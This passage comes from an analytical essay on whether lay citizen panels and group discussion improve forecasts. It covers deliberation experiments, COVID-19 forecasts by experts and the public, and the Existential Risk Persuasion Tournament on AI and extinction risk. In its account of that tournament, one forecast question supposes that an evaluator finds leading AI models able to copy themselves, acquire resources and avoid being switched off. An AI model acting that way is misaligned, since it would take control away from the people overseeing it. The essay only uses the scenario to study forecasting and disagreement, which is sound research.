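Sclove, one of the strongest American advocates of citizen panels, conceded in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010) that lay participants often reach conclusions within the range of the testimony they have heard. If so, the choice of witnesses limits what a panel is likely to foresee.

He also describes an exception. In 2006, another 15-member panel in Boston discussed biomonitoring, the measurement of chemicals in people's bodies. It made at least two recommendations that experts had apparently not made before: to keep the results out of people's medical records unless they gave permission, and to use the data to encourage greener chemistry. The first shows an awareness of how records can hurt people, but both are proposals rather than predictions.

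Phil Bereano, one of the experts in 1997, thought he saw another exception when he watched the 1999 Danish conference on genetically modified food. In the Loka Institute's *Citizens Panel on Gene-Modified Food* (1999), he praised the citizens for going beyond expert testimony that he considered unbalanced in some respects. But Bereano was a well-known critic of biotechnology, and the panel was also critical of it, so he may have been inclined to find the panelists perceptive.

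According to Sclove, Americans had adapted European methods of participatory technology assessment at least 16 times by 2010. One of these projects, the National Citizens' Technology Forum, did record participants' opinions before and after. In March 2008, it brought together 74 people in six states to consider technologies that might greatly enhance human abilities. They read a 61-page briefing, met in person over two weekends and held nine two-hour sessions online. The share who expected the social benefits to exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%, a net change of about 12 people.

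Taking part evidently changed some minds, but Sclove mentions no comparison group, so the briefing may have caused much of the change. Because the question mixes forecasts with values, no later event can show whether the group was closer to the truth at 82% or at 66%.

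## Lay groups that discuss before they estimate

Psychologists have tested discussion on questions with checkable answers. They ask lay people for a number, let them discuss it, and measure the error before and after. Some of these experiments included the comparison group that the National Citizens' Technology Forum seems to have lacked. Most of the results favour discussion, but identifying the kind of improvement each experiment found takes a little arithmetic.

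### What averaging can and cannot do

Suppose several people estimate a quantity whose true value is T, and the average of their estimates is m. A person who says x has an error made up of two gaps, one between the person and the group and one between the group and the truth:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Now square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term vanishes, because gaps from an average always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives an identity that holds for any set of numbers:

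(m − T)² = average of (x − T)² − average of (x − m)²

In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Here are two groups of three people who try to guess a true value of 40:

| Estimates | Average | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 60 | 30 | 567 | 467 | 100 |
| 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 787 | 3 | 784 |

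The people who guessed 10, 20 and 60 were wrong in different directions, so most of their error cancelled. Those who guessed 10, 12 and 14 agreed closely but were all far too low. Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, so inviting more people doesn't help much. If each estimate contains a shared error b and an independent personal error with variance v, the average of n people has an expected squared error of b² + v/n. With b at 28 and v at 400, the expected squared error is about 813 for a panel of 14 and 784 for a survey of 1,400.

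The identity also covers probabilities, because a Brier score is a squared error. A group's average probability therefore scores at least as well as its members do on average, but it can still score worse than most of them. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), a sceptical analysis of almost 10,000 sets of economic forecasts, found that the crowd beat every one of its members in less than 2% of cases, and beat most of them in less than 70%.

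Discussion usually brings people's estimates closer together, which lowers their variance. Suppose the true value is 40, and three people who estimated 10, 20 and 60 all settle on 30 after discussion. Each person is now closer to the truth, and the average individual squared error has dropped from 567 to 100. But the average of their estimates was already 30, with a squared error of 100, so the crowd's estimate is no more accurate. For the crowd to improve, discussion has to reduce the average individual squared error by more than it reduces the variance. Many claims that discussion "improves accuracy" are only about individual estimates.

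### One minute of discussion

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment, held at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in September 2015. There, 5,180 people in the audience answered eight general-knowledge questions on paper, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight, while a sixth person wrote the answers down. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again, alone.

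Many groups handed in incomplete sheets, so the main comparison uses 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 private first answers. Navajas and colleagues then repeated the procedure in a laboratory with 100 students, and the average of four student groups was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 people in the hall.

A second chance to think doesn't seem to explain this. On the four questions that nobody discussed, the second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, although these questions are an imperfect control because they didn't get an extra minute of attention. Within each group, members' answers moved closer together, but different groups moved in different directions, so the variance between groups grew. The agreed answers were also less biased than the average of the members' first answers.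 The greater variance between groups and the lower bias both reduced the crowd's error.

A single group's answer was no better than the average of five private first answers, and the advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of three or more groups. A Danish consensus conference has one panel and one report, so it resembles the single group. German planning cells, which run many groups in parallel, are closer to the design that produced the advantage. Members' private answers after the discussion, averaged together, were on the whole even more accurate than the agreed ones. Organisers who want a number can therefore let people talk without making them agree, which also avoids the usual objection to consensus.

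The comparison with the crowd's average may overstate the benefit of discussion a little, because wild guesses can distort an average. When people privately estimated the price of a barrel of oil in 1970, their mean answer was 6,445 cents and their median was 150, while the true price was 180. The median was exactly right for the number of times a song contains the word "alegría", but much too low on the other two questions that groups discussed. Navajas and colleagues also discarded extreme answers before averaging, and the group answers beat a simulation in which each group took its members' median. So discussion probably did help, though a better way of combining the private answers would have narrowed the gap on some questions.

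A more serious limitation is that the questions were trivia. Their answers already existed, and a few people in the hall probably knew some of them.

The audience did worst on two questions that no group discussed. Asked how many emperors the Roman Empire had, people said 19.5 on average, while the answer on the researchers' list was 131. They also thought the Empire State Building had about 19 lifts, when it has 73. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, the psychologist Tom Stafford assumes that people relied on the famous emperors they could remember. He adds that somebody in such a large audience must have been close to the right number, but the majority's answers outweighed that person's. The experiment can't show whether talking with that person would have helped.

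### Larger groups and the lifts question

In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) did have people discuss the lifts question. They recruited 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French towns and seated them in 33 groups of roughly 20 to 210 people, each working on one problem. People first wrote down five answers in silence over about five minutes. They then talked to those sitting around them for ten minutes, writing down an answer every minute.

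Discussion greatly improved answers to logic puzzles. In one, a baguette and a candy cost €1.10 together, the baguette costs €1 more than the candy, and the task is to find the price of the candy (5 cents, not 10). Discussion raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 91% on this puzzle and from 12% to 84% on another. Someone who solves such a puzzle can prove the answer to a neighbour, who can then prove it to the next person.

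The factual questions had no such proofs. All six groups that discussed the lifts moved their estimates closer to 73. But the average error fell only from 55 to 48, so most of the shared underestimate remained after ten minutes of discussion.

When people estimated the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup, the average individual error fell from 96 to 52, but the crowd's estimate did not improve overall. It got worse in two groups and better in two. The people with the wildest guesses moved towards the middle, which made them more accurate but left the average about as wrong as before.

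Discussion made the crowd's factual estimate worse only in those two World Cup groups, and with four groups in total, that could easily be chance. Mercier and Claidière conclude that discussion never consistently harmed the collective answer and often improved it. That is a fair reading, and it counts against the old worry that conversation makes a crowd less accurate by destroying its independence. It does not show that discussion can correct a bias that all of a panel's members shared from the start.

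Mercier and Claidière also asked two questions without a correct answer, such as how much compensation someone should get for losing a little finger at work. They had expected discussion to have no systematic effect on these value judgments. They draw no strong conclusion from the answers, which were hard to compare because some people proposed a monthly allowance and others the medical costs.

### Breaking a question into parts

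*Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a group can reach a joint number through discussion. Suppose four people privately guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. They could drop the extremes and average the other two. Or they could put their guesses aside and reason that the tower is about as tall as a building of 100 storeys, at 3.5 metres each. Both methods give 350 metres, and the true height is 324. Physicists call the second method Fermi estimation. Unlike averaging, it doesn't depend on the first guesses, so a group can use it even if all those guesses were bad.

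In the first of three studies, 500 people in Argentina discussed general-knowledge questions in groups of four by text chat, with five minutes per question. The answers they agreed on had 39% less error than the averages of the members' first guesses. Ten trained raters then read the conversations and scored how far each group had broken the problem down. Groups that did this more made smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and it may exist because cleverer groups are more inclined to calculate.

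To find out whether the method itself helped, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues randomly assigned 60 new groups either to break the problem into parts or to share their numbers and combine them. Groups that broke the problem down had lower error, but the effect was small, at 0.26 standard deviations. If the errors followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen group using this method would beat a randomly chosen group that combined its numbers about 57% of the time. The study had no groups that discussed without instructions, so it doesn't show how much telling people to break the problem down would improve an ordinary discussion.

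The last study compared people who broke problems down in groups with people who did it alone, typing their reasoning into a chat window that nobody else could see. Those working alone are close to the comparison group that most panel studies lack. Both improved, but those in groups improved by 0.58 standard deviations more. Some of that extra gain may have come from averaging, because a person in a group of four hears three other views and can move towards the middle.

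### Forecasts of real events

*Democratic Forecast* (Dezecache, Dockendorff and colleagues, 2022) applied the method, previously used on trivia, to predictions by lay people. Discussion and consensus made individual predictions significantly more accurate. They also improved the crowd's forecast, which is what an organiser needs. The average of as few as two consensus predictions was more accurate than the combined predictions of 100 individuals who had not talked.

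Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan (2021), in *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*, set a harder test. They gave 193 volunteers eight yes-or-no questions from a forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency. The questions were obscure, so participants were unlikely to know much about them. Each person first gave a probability without looking anything up, revised it after searching the web alone, and then joined an online chat where the group had to agree on a forecast. The researchers waited about six months for the outcomes and paid participants for accuracy.

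In the researchers' statistical model, the typical individual Brier score (from 0 to 1, where lower is better) was 0.11 for first guesses and 0.12 after the web search, so searching alone did not improve accuracy. After the chat, private forecasts scored about 0.07 and agreed forecasts about 0.06. Pescetelli and colleagues also found a gain over the first guesses when they compared the groups' combined forecasts, so the improvement did not come merely from people moving towards the middle.

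Most of the events did not happen, so a group that only became more confident in answering "no" would have looked more skilful. For example, someone who moves from 30% to 10% on an event that doesn't happen improves their score from 0.09 to 0.01, whatever the reason for the move. Pescetelli and colleagues found no general tendency to say "no" in the first guesses, and the chats were mostly about evidence, but eight questions are too few to rule this explanation out.

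They also varied the size and make-up of the groups. Combining several groups of about five worked better than one group of about 25, in line with the Buenos Aires result. Diversity helped the large groups but seemed to make the small ones slightly worse. The researchers suggest that a large mixed group is more likely to include someone who knows about the subject. That explanation only partly fits their data, and the diversity effect didn't survive a strict correction for multiple tests. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a panel will forecast better because its organisers chose a varied membership.

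Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami (2023), in *Compromising improves forecasting*, cite an estimate that when competitive forecasters discuss their predictions, about half of the improvement comes from cancelling random noise, a quarter from reducing bias and a quarter from sharing information. An organiser can get some of the noise reduction without discussion by averaging private forecasts. Ferreiro and colleagues did something similar with old data from 3,067 participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and found that team averages were more accurate than individuals. The identity more or less guarantees such a result, so only the size of the gain is informative. The participants were also not typical citizens, since 77% had a university degree and 81% were men.

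### What voters know about elections

Discussion can only pool what people know, and two kinds of surveys give an idea of how much that is. Neither involves any discussion.

Pollsters usually ask people how they will vote. Some also ask them to forecast who will win. The political scientist Andreas Graefe examined 217 surveys that asked for such forecasts in American presidential elections between 1932 and 2012. In 193 of them, most respondents named the winner. In the later elections, these forecasts also predicted vote shares better than ordinary polls did.

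The likely reason is that people know something about how their friends, relatives and colleagues will vote. If 1,000 respondents each know how ten other people plan to vote, the survey indirectly covers up to 10,000 voters. No single expert could provide this information, because no expert has met all those people. Some of the respondents' skill also comes from polls they see in the news.

This last point may explain some of the failures. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* notes that most people wrongly predicted the result of the 2016 presidential election. Polls and commentators had mostly favoured Hillary Clinton, and people who rely on the same reports tend to make the same mistake.

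The "surprisingly popular" method is designed to find the correct answer when only a minority knows it. Each person answers the question and estimates how many others will give the same answer. For example, most people think that Los Angeles is west of Reno, Nevada. Those who know it is east of Reno often expect to be outnumbered, so the correct answer is more popular than people predicted, and the method selects it. However, researchers have rarely tried the method on future events, and it works only if a minority knows the answer.

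### What the public knew about COVID-19

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 lay people how bad the pandemic would be by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). They found the experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, through social media.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Lay median |
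|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections in the UK | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 |

(All the outcomes except the number of deaths are themselves estimates.)

The experts did better on every question, though both groups badly underestimated the number of deaths. Even the quarter of lay people who scored highest on a numeracy test gave a median estimate of only 25,000 deaths. The sample included more than 2,000 lay people, so random errors should have largely cancelled out, leaving an error that most of them shared.

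Participants also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. For UK deaths, only 36% of the experts' ranges and 10% of the lay people's contained the actual number. The lay people were less accurate than the experts and more overconfident. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, based on a survey a month earlier, similarly found that healthcare workers underestimated the pandemic and other people underestimated it more.

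The table also shows that breaking a problem into parts can make an estimate worse when people misjudge the parts. Total deaths are infections multiplied by the death rate. Multiplying the experts' two UK medians gives 38,000 deaths, which is closer to the truth than their direct guess of 30,000. The lay medians give 10,000, which is further from the truth than their direct guess of 20,000. Lay respondents overestimated the death rate more than threefold but put infections about 25 times too low, so the product was too low. Respondents didn't discuss their estimates in this survey, and a group might have caught the problem.

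The experts were more likely to have seen preliminary estimates of the death rate, but that doesn't make their advantage unfair, because knowing where to find such figures is a large part of expertise. A better objection is that credentials matter less than practice. Recchia and colleagues point out that a group of practised forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, seems to have beaten infectious disease modellers on several questions about COVID-19.

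Specialists don't always beat the public, either. In a tournament on changes in society, social scientists were on average no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public, or than simple statistical models. Those who had studied the subject being forecast did better.

### When knowledge is spread out

Lay crowds do well when many people each hold a different piece of the relevant knowledge. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* adds that crowds are especially useful when nobody can tell in advance who has the pieces. Elections meet both conditions. The COVID-19 questions did not, because the best evidence was in a few reports and data sets. Almost everyone in Britain was living through the pandemic in April 2020, but they could learn little about the national total from their own surroundings.

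Even when members of a group know different things, discussion may not bring that knowledge out. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" experiments, in which they give some facts to every member and others to only one. The shared facts favor a worse option, so the group has to pool everything to find the best one, and most groups fail. A chair can reduce this risk by asking members to write down what they know before anyone speaks, so that a fact known to only one person is recorded even if that person never finds a good moment to raise it.

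### What carries over to AI capabilities

Forecasts of AI capabilities fit these conditions badly. Suppose the best models can finish software tasks that take a programmer 16 hours, and a panel has to predict when they will manage 160-hour tasks. Any group of citizens can break this question down and do the arithmetic. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, which will take about 13 months if task length doubles every four months and about 27 if it doubles every eight. But the doubling time has to come from tests of AI models, not from the members' own experience.

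The organisers could put the doubling time in the briefing. The panel's forecast might then be quite good, but much of its accuracy would come from whoever wrote the briefing. If that person had left out an important trend, the members would be in the same position as the Danish panel that was given an incomplete account of gene therapy patents.

A lay panel may also share a bias about AI. Its members will have seen many of the same news stories and used the same few chatbots, perhaps in older or cheaper versions than the best available. Rapid growth makes the problem worse, since the lay people's largest error about COVID-19 concerned the number of infections, which can multiply within weeks. Specialists may have the same problem, since both AI experts and skilled forecasters underestimated AI progress in a tournament that began in 2022.

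Discussion would probably reduce such a bias but not remove it. Discussion worked on logic puzzles because somebody could prove the answer. An engineer who expects fast progress can offer arguments and graphs but no proof, and a confident sceptic at the same table may be just as persuasive. The lifts question is probably a better guide, and there people moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough.

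*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether language models forecast better after they review each other's reasoning. A mixed group of models with the same information reduced its error by about 4%, on a score similar in purpose to the Brier score. Three copies of the same model did not improve. The parallel with lay groups is loose, because people are much less alike than copies of a model, but the result suggests that discussion helps little if everyone starts from the same assumptions.

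### What carries over to adoption and everyday effects

Adoption and everyday effects fit the conditions much better. A teacher knows whether colleagues let a chatbot write their school reports, and a nurse knows whether her ward's staff trust a note-taking tool or ignore it. This knowledge is spread across thousands of workplaces, much as knowledge of voting plans is spread across families.

However, this argument favours large surveys more than small panels, which are too small to estimate proportions accurately. Suppose that 40% of workplaces will adopt some tool within a year, and each of 14 panel members correctly predicts what their own workplace will do. The panel's estimate will still typically be off by about 13 percentage points by chance, compared with about 1.5 points for a survey of 1,000 people.

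A panel is more useful for finding out why. The nurse might explain that her colleagues will drop the tool after a month because checking every line it writes takes longer than writing the notes themselves. A survey designer might never have thought to ask about this. Once the panel has raised it, a survey can measure how many wards have the same problem, and forecasters can account for it.

Local knowledge also gets out of date. It covers how people use AI now, so it is more reliable for forecasting next spring than 2035, when the tools may have little in common with today's. To forecast 2035, the panel would first need someone else to tell it what AI will be able to do by then.

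An organiser who wants probability estimates from a citizen panel could use most of the procedure from these experiments. In a panel of 15, members would first give their probabilities privately, then split into three groups of five to break the question into parts. They would then give private probabilities again, and the organiser would average these. This would add perhaps an hour to a programme that already takes several days.

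## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 to 2025

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, as in many of the experiments above, participants made private estimates, discussed them and then revised them. But the tournament lasted for months, and its questions were about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. Its main subject was existential risk, meaning the chance that AI, nuclear war, a pandemic or something else would wipe out humanity. Participants also answered dozens of shorter-run questions, and in 2025 the institute scored the first of these. It had also put some of the tournament's questions to ordinary college graduates, which allows a rare comparison of lay people, experts and skilled forecasters.

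### How the tournament worked

Williams, who summarised some of the results with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate, mostly on political and economic questions that would be settled within a year or two. The experts studied or worked on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats.

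Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). First, participants made forecasts privately. They then joined online teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and participants debated and revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make last changes.

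Teams also wrote a shared page that gave the best arguments for their median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and the points on which members still disagreed. A Danish consensus report leaves most of this out.

The institute paid for both accuracy and persuasion. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the tournament's results, the tournament had 59 questions, and accuracy prizes for the questions about 2024 and 2030 were due after those dates. For persuasion, teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to reward participants, so the institute also tried paying bonuses to people who both argued persuasively and predicted other participants' forecasts well. These bonuses reward knowing what others think, which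 may or may not correlate with accuracy.

Neither group was a random sample. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote figures from the full results showing that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. Among the superforecasters, three told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

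### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, counting each date as a separate question. These 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores in standard deviations, which measure how widely the participants' scores varied.

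Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The public sample scored much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. If scores follow a bell curve, someone at that level would beat only about 3 participants in 100.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical participant above roughly 84% of the others. Some gain is nearly automatic, as the error identity for averages shows, but one standard deviation is large. It is also far larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters, so for these questions, combining many forecasts mattered more than choosing the right kind of forecaster.

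The individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Even the combined forecasts beat only the first rule, and the evidence for that is weak.

The forecasters did less badly than this suggests, because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who gives a nuclear attack a 3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0009 if it doesn't happen, while the "no change" rule gets a perfect 0. The rule scores slightly better in every year without an attack, but it scores 1, the worst possible, in a year with one. Still, an organiser who wants a number for next year should probably start with the trend line, which costs almost nothing, and ask a panel what might disrupt the trend.

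### AI went faster than either group expected

The participants did badly on AI progress. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

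| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row were a yes-or-no question whose answer was yes, the superforecasters' average Brier score would be 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. This comparison is harsh because all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who got that wrong was likely to miss all four. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended.

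The two groups tied overall even though the experts did much better on AI, probably in part because the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology and were wrong. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts' optimism about technology made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, and the scores provide no evidence that they knew in advance which field would speed up.

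An earlier contest had similar results on AI. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts of AI benchmark results that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were better calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The Metaculus result may encourage people who trust open crowds, though people who choose to forecast AI benchmarks on a website are hardly typical citizens.

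These results count against using lay panels to forecast AI capabilities. In some ways the superforecasters were an ideal lay panel. Most were outsiders to the field, but they were practised at weighing evidence, had months to study, earned money for being right, and could question AI experts on their own teams. Their forecasts at the end of that process, which the 2025 scores use, still gave the actual results less than half the probability that the experts' did. A panel of 14 citizens would have less practice and perhaps five days. It might benefit from focusing on fewer than 59 questions, but it is hard to see why it would do better.

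More of the tournament's forecasts can be checked in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### What months of debate changed

The sharpest dispute was over whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Before any discussion, the AI experts put the chance at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. By the end the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

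The gap therefore shrank by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. But the experts' figure, which had been 12 times the superforecasters' at the start, was still about 8 times as high at the end. Anyone who multiplies the probability of harm by the size of the loss would get answers that differ by the same factor. The two groups' estimates were also on opposite sides of 1% both before and after the debate, which would matter to a government that wanted to keep the risk below that level.

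Even this movement may not be due to persuasion. Nearly all of it came from the experts, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that news during the tournament might have made them less worried. Karger also distrusts the statistical test that found the narrowing significant, because it treats the forecasts as independent. Dropouts are another possible cause. One reader of the institute's announcement puts the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the most worried experts tended to leave, the experts' figure could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

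Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger, who had hoped for more, read many of the exchanges as they happened. In one typical case, an expert cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and the two argued without progress. Other exchanges did persuade people, mainly when someone pointed out a fact that the other person had forgotten. The logic puzzles at the science festival had shown the same pattern, but nobody can prove a probability of extinction the way they can prove the answer to a puzzle.

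The format didn't help. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained that the discussion was slow and in writing. One often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. This person also never got to know about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous, and would have preferred a team of three to five. Another wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

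The institute then tried a more intensive version, with 22 people whose views on AI were further apart. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their estimates barely converged. This suggests that slow replies and anonymous usernames were not the only causes of the first result.

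The 22 also looked for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The best one they found would, on average, close only about 1 point of the 25-point gap by 2030. A little algebra shows why. One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance, and said that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent person's current estimate has to equal the average of their possible future ones, so if x is their estimate when the event doesn't happen,

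0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x

which makes x about 0.09%. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if the evaluator reached that conclusion, but they were 99% sure that they would end up almost exactly where they began.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Very bad outcomes included extinction, and the loss of at least half the population along with a large drop in well-being. The sceptics evidently also thought AI was dangerous, but expected the danger to arrive later.

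General outlook seems to matter as well. In the original tournament, people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. But experts and superforecasters gave almost the same figure, 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where they had a long record of past impacts to work from.

Karger and colleagues offer the less flattering explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate does suggest a bias, but the pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only after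 decades of progress would make the same forecasts.

Karger suggests that the two sides might still agree about what to do, for example that AI companies should be legally liable for harm. That is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it.

### Why the accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long run

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, so the near-term scores did not show which side to trust about extinction.

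One reason is that the two sides hardly disagreed about the short run. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed considerably more about nearer-term AI outcomes than about AI risks. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-run questions on which their median forecasts differed much. Where the forecasts were similar, the outcomes could do little to show which group understood the world better.

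This can happen even if they have very different futures in mind. Suppose some measure of AI's effects is 1 today, and one person expects it to double every year while another expects it to rise by 1 every year. Both predict 2 for next year, but for ten years from now, the first predicts 1,024 and the second 11.

The long-run estimates also depended on things no benchmark measures, such as whether developers would make AI systems follow human values, governments would regulate them, and people would use risky ones. The two groups differed widely on economic growth, for instance. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

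Finally, with only 38 questions, luck has a large influence on scores and could hide a weak link between accuracy and views on risk.

On AI in particular, the more worried group made the better forecasts. This is some evidence that the superforecasters generally underestimated the pace of AI progress, and it should count somewhat against the sceptics' case, which rested partly on timing. But it provides little evidence about whether fast progress leads to extinction, which is the larger part of the dispute.

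Decision-makers have no good way to choose between 3% and 0.38%. Karger advises trying both figures and being less confident in the decision if it changes. This is sensible, but a government still wouldn't know what to do when the two figures support opposite policies.

### What the public survey measured

The public sample is the part of the project closest to a citizen panel, but Williams describes it as a survey of college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, who answered a subset of the questions. They joined no teams, heard no experts and gave no reasons for their answers. The 1.82 standard deviations therefore measure lay people's accuracy, not the effect of deliberation.

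Some of the gap between the tournament participants and the college graduates must come from effort rather than knowledge or skill, because the participants spent months on their forecasts while the graduates only filled in a survey. The graduates were also better educated than most people, so a group drawn by lot might have done even worse.

The figure is also weak evidence about AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only superforecasters' and experts' probabilities for the AI benchmarks. It doesn't specify whether the public's score covers any AI questions, or how the institute compared people who had answered different sets of questions. The gap could be larger or smaller for AI than for hydrogen prices.

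Taking the median of the graduates' forecasts might have closed part of the gap. If this had helped them as much as it helped the tournament participants, their median would have scored 0.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, better than about 21% of participants. It would probably have helped them less, because lay people often err in the same direction, as they did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

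Some of the graduates' answers contain mistakes that a discussion might have caught. Their median forecast for the year of human extinction was 2500, but their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion. About 130 million people are born each year, and at that rate there would be 9 billion births in about 70 years and 62 billion by 2500. Birth rates may fall a long way, but Williams still considers 9 billion too low for that date. The experts and superforecasters had talked for months, but their two medians were not fully consistent either. At today's birth rate, their forecasts of future births were 3 to 4 times too low for their own extinction dates, though falling birth rates could explain that.

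Another result matters more for anyone who plans to ask citizens for probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that members of the public, recruited through the survey website Prolific, first put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, between the experts' figure and the superforecasters'. After the researchers showed these participants the known probabilities of several unlikely events and asked again, the median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

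It is unclear which answer was closer to what people believed. The comparisons may have helped them express a very small probability for the first time, or people may have copied the scale in front of them. When the researchers removed the lowest of the comparison figures, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Either way, a page of examples changed people's answers far more than months of argument changed the experts'. Whoever wrote the briefing for a citizen panel on AI risk could move the panel's estimate across any plausible risk threshold without telling it anything about AI.

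To test deliberation, the institute would have had to send lay teams through the same four stages, alongside a comparison group, and collect everyone's first forecasts on the short-run questions. It has too few first forecasts even from the superforecasters and experts, because people answered more of the questions as the tournament went on. Karger calls this shortage a flaw of the project. The 2025 scores therefore cannot show whether the debate made anyone's short-run forecasts more accurate.

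## Public, expert and AI forecasts of AI progress, 2025 and 2026

The 2022 tournament did not establish how well the public forecasts AI progress. In its next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asks all three groups the same questions about AI. LEAP began in the summer of 2025 and, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, is planned to run for three years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the surveys are monthly and the experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists.

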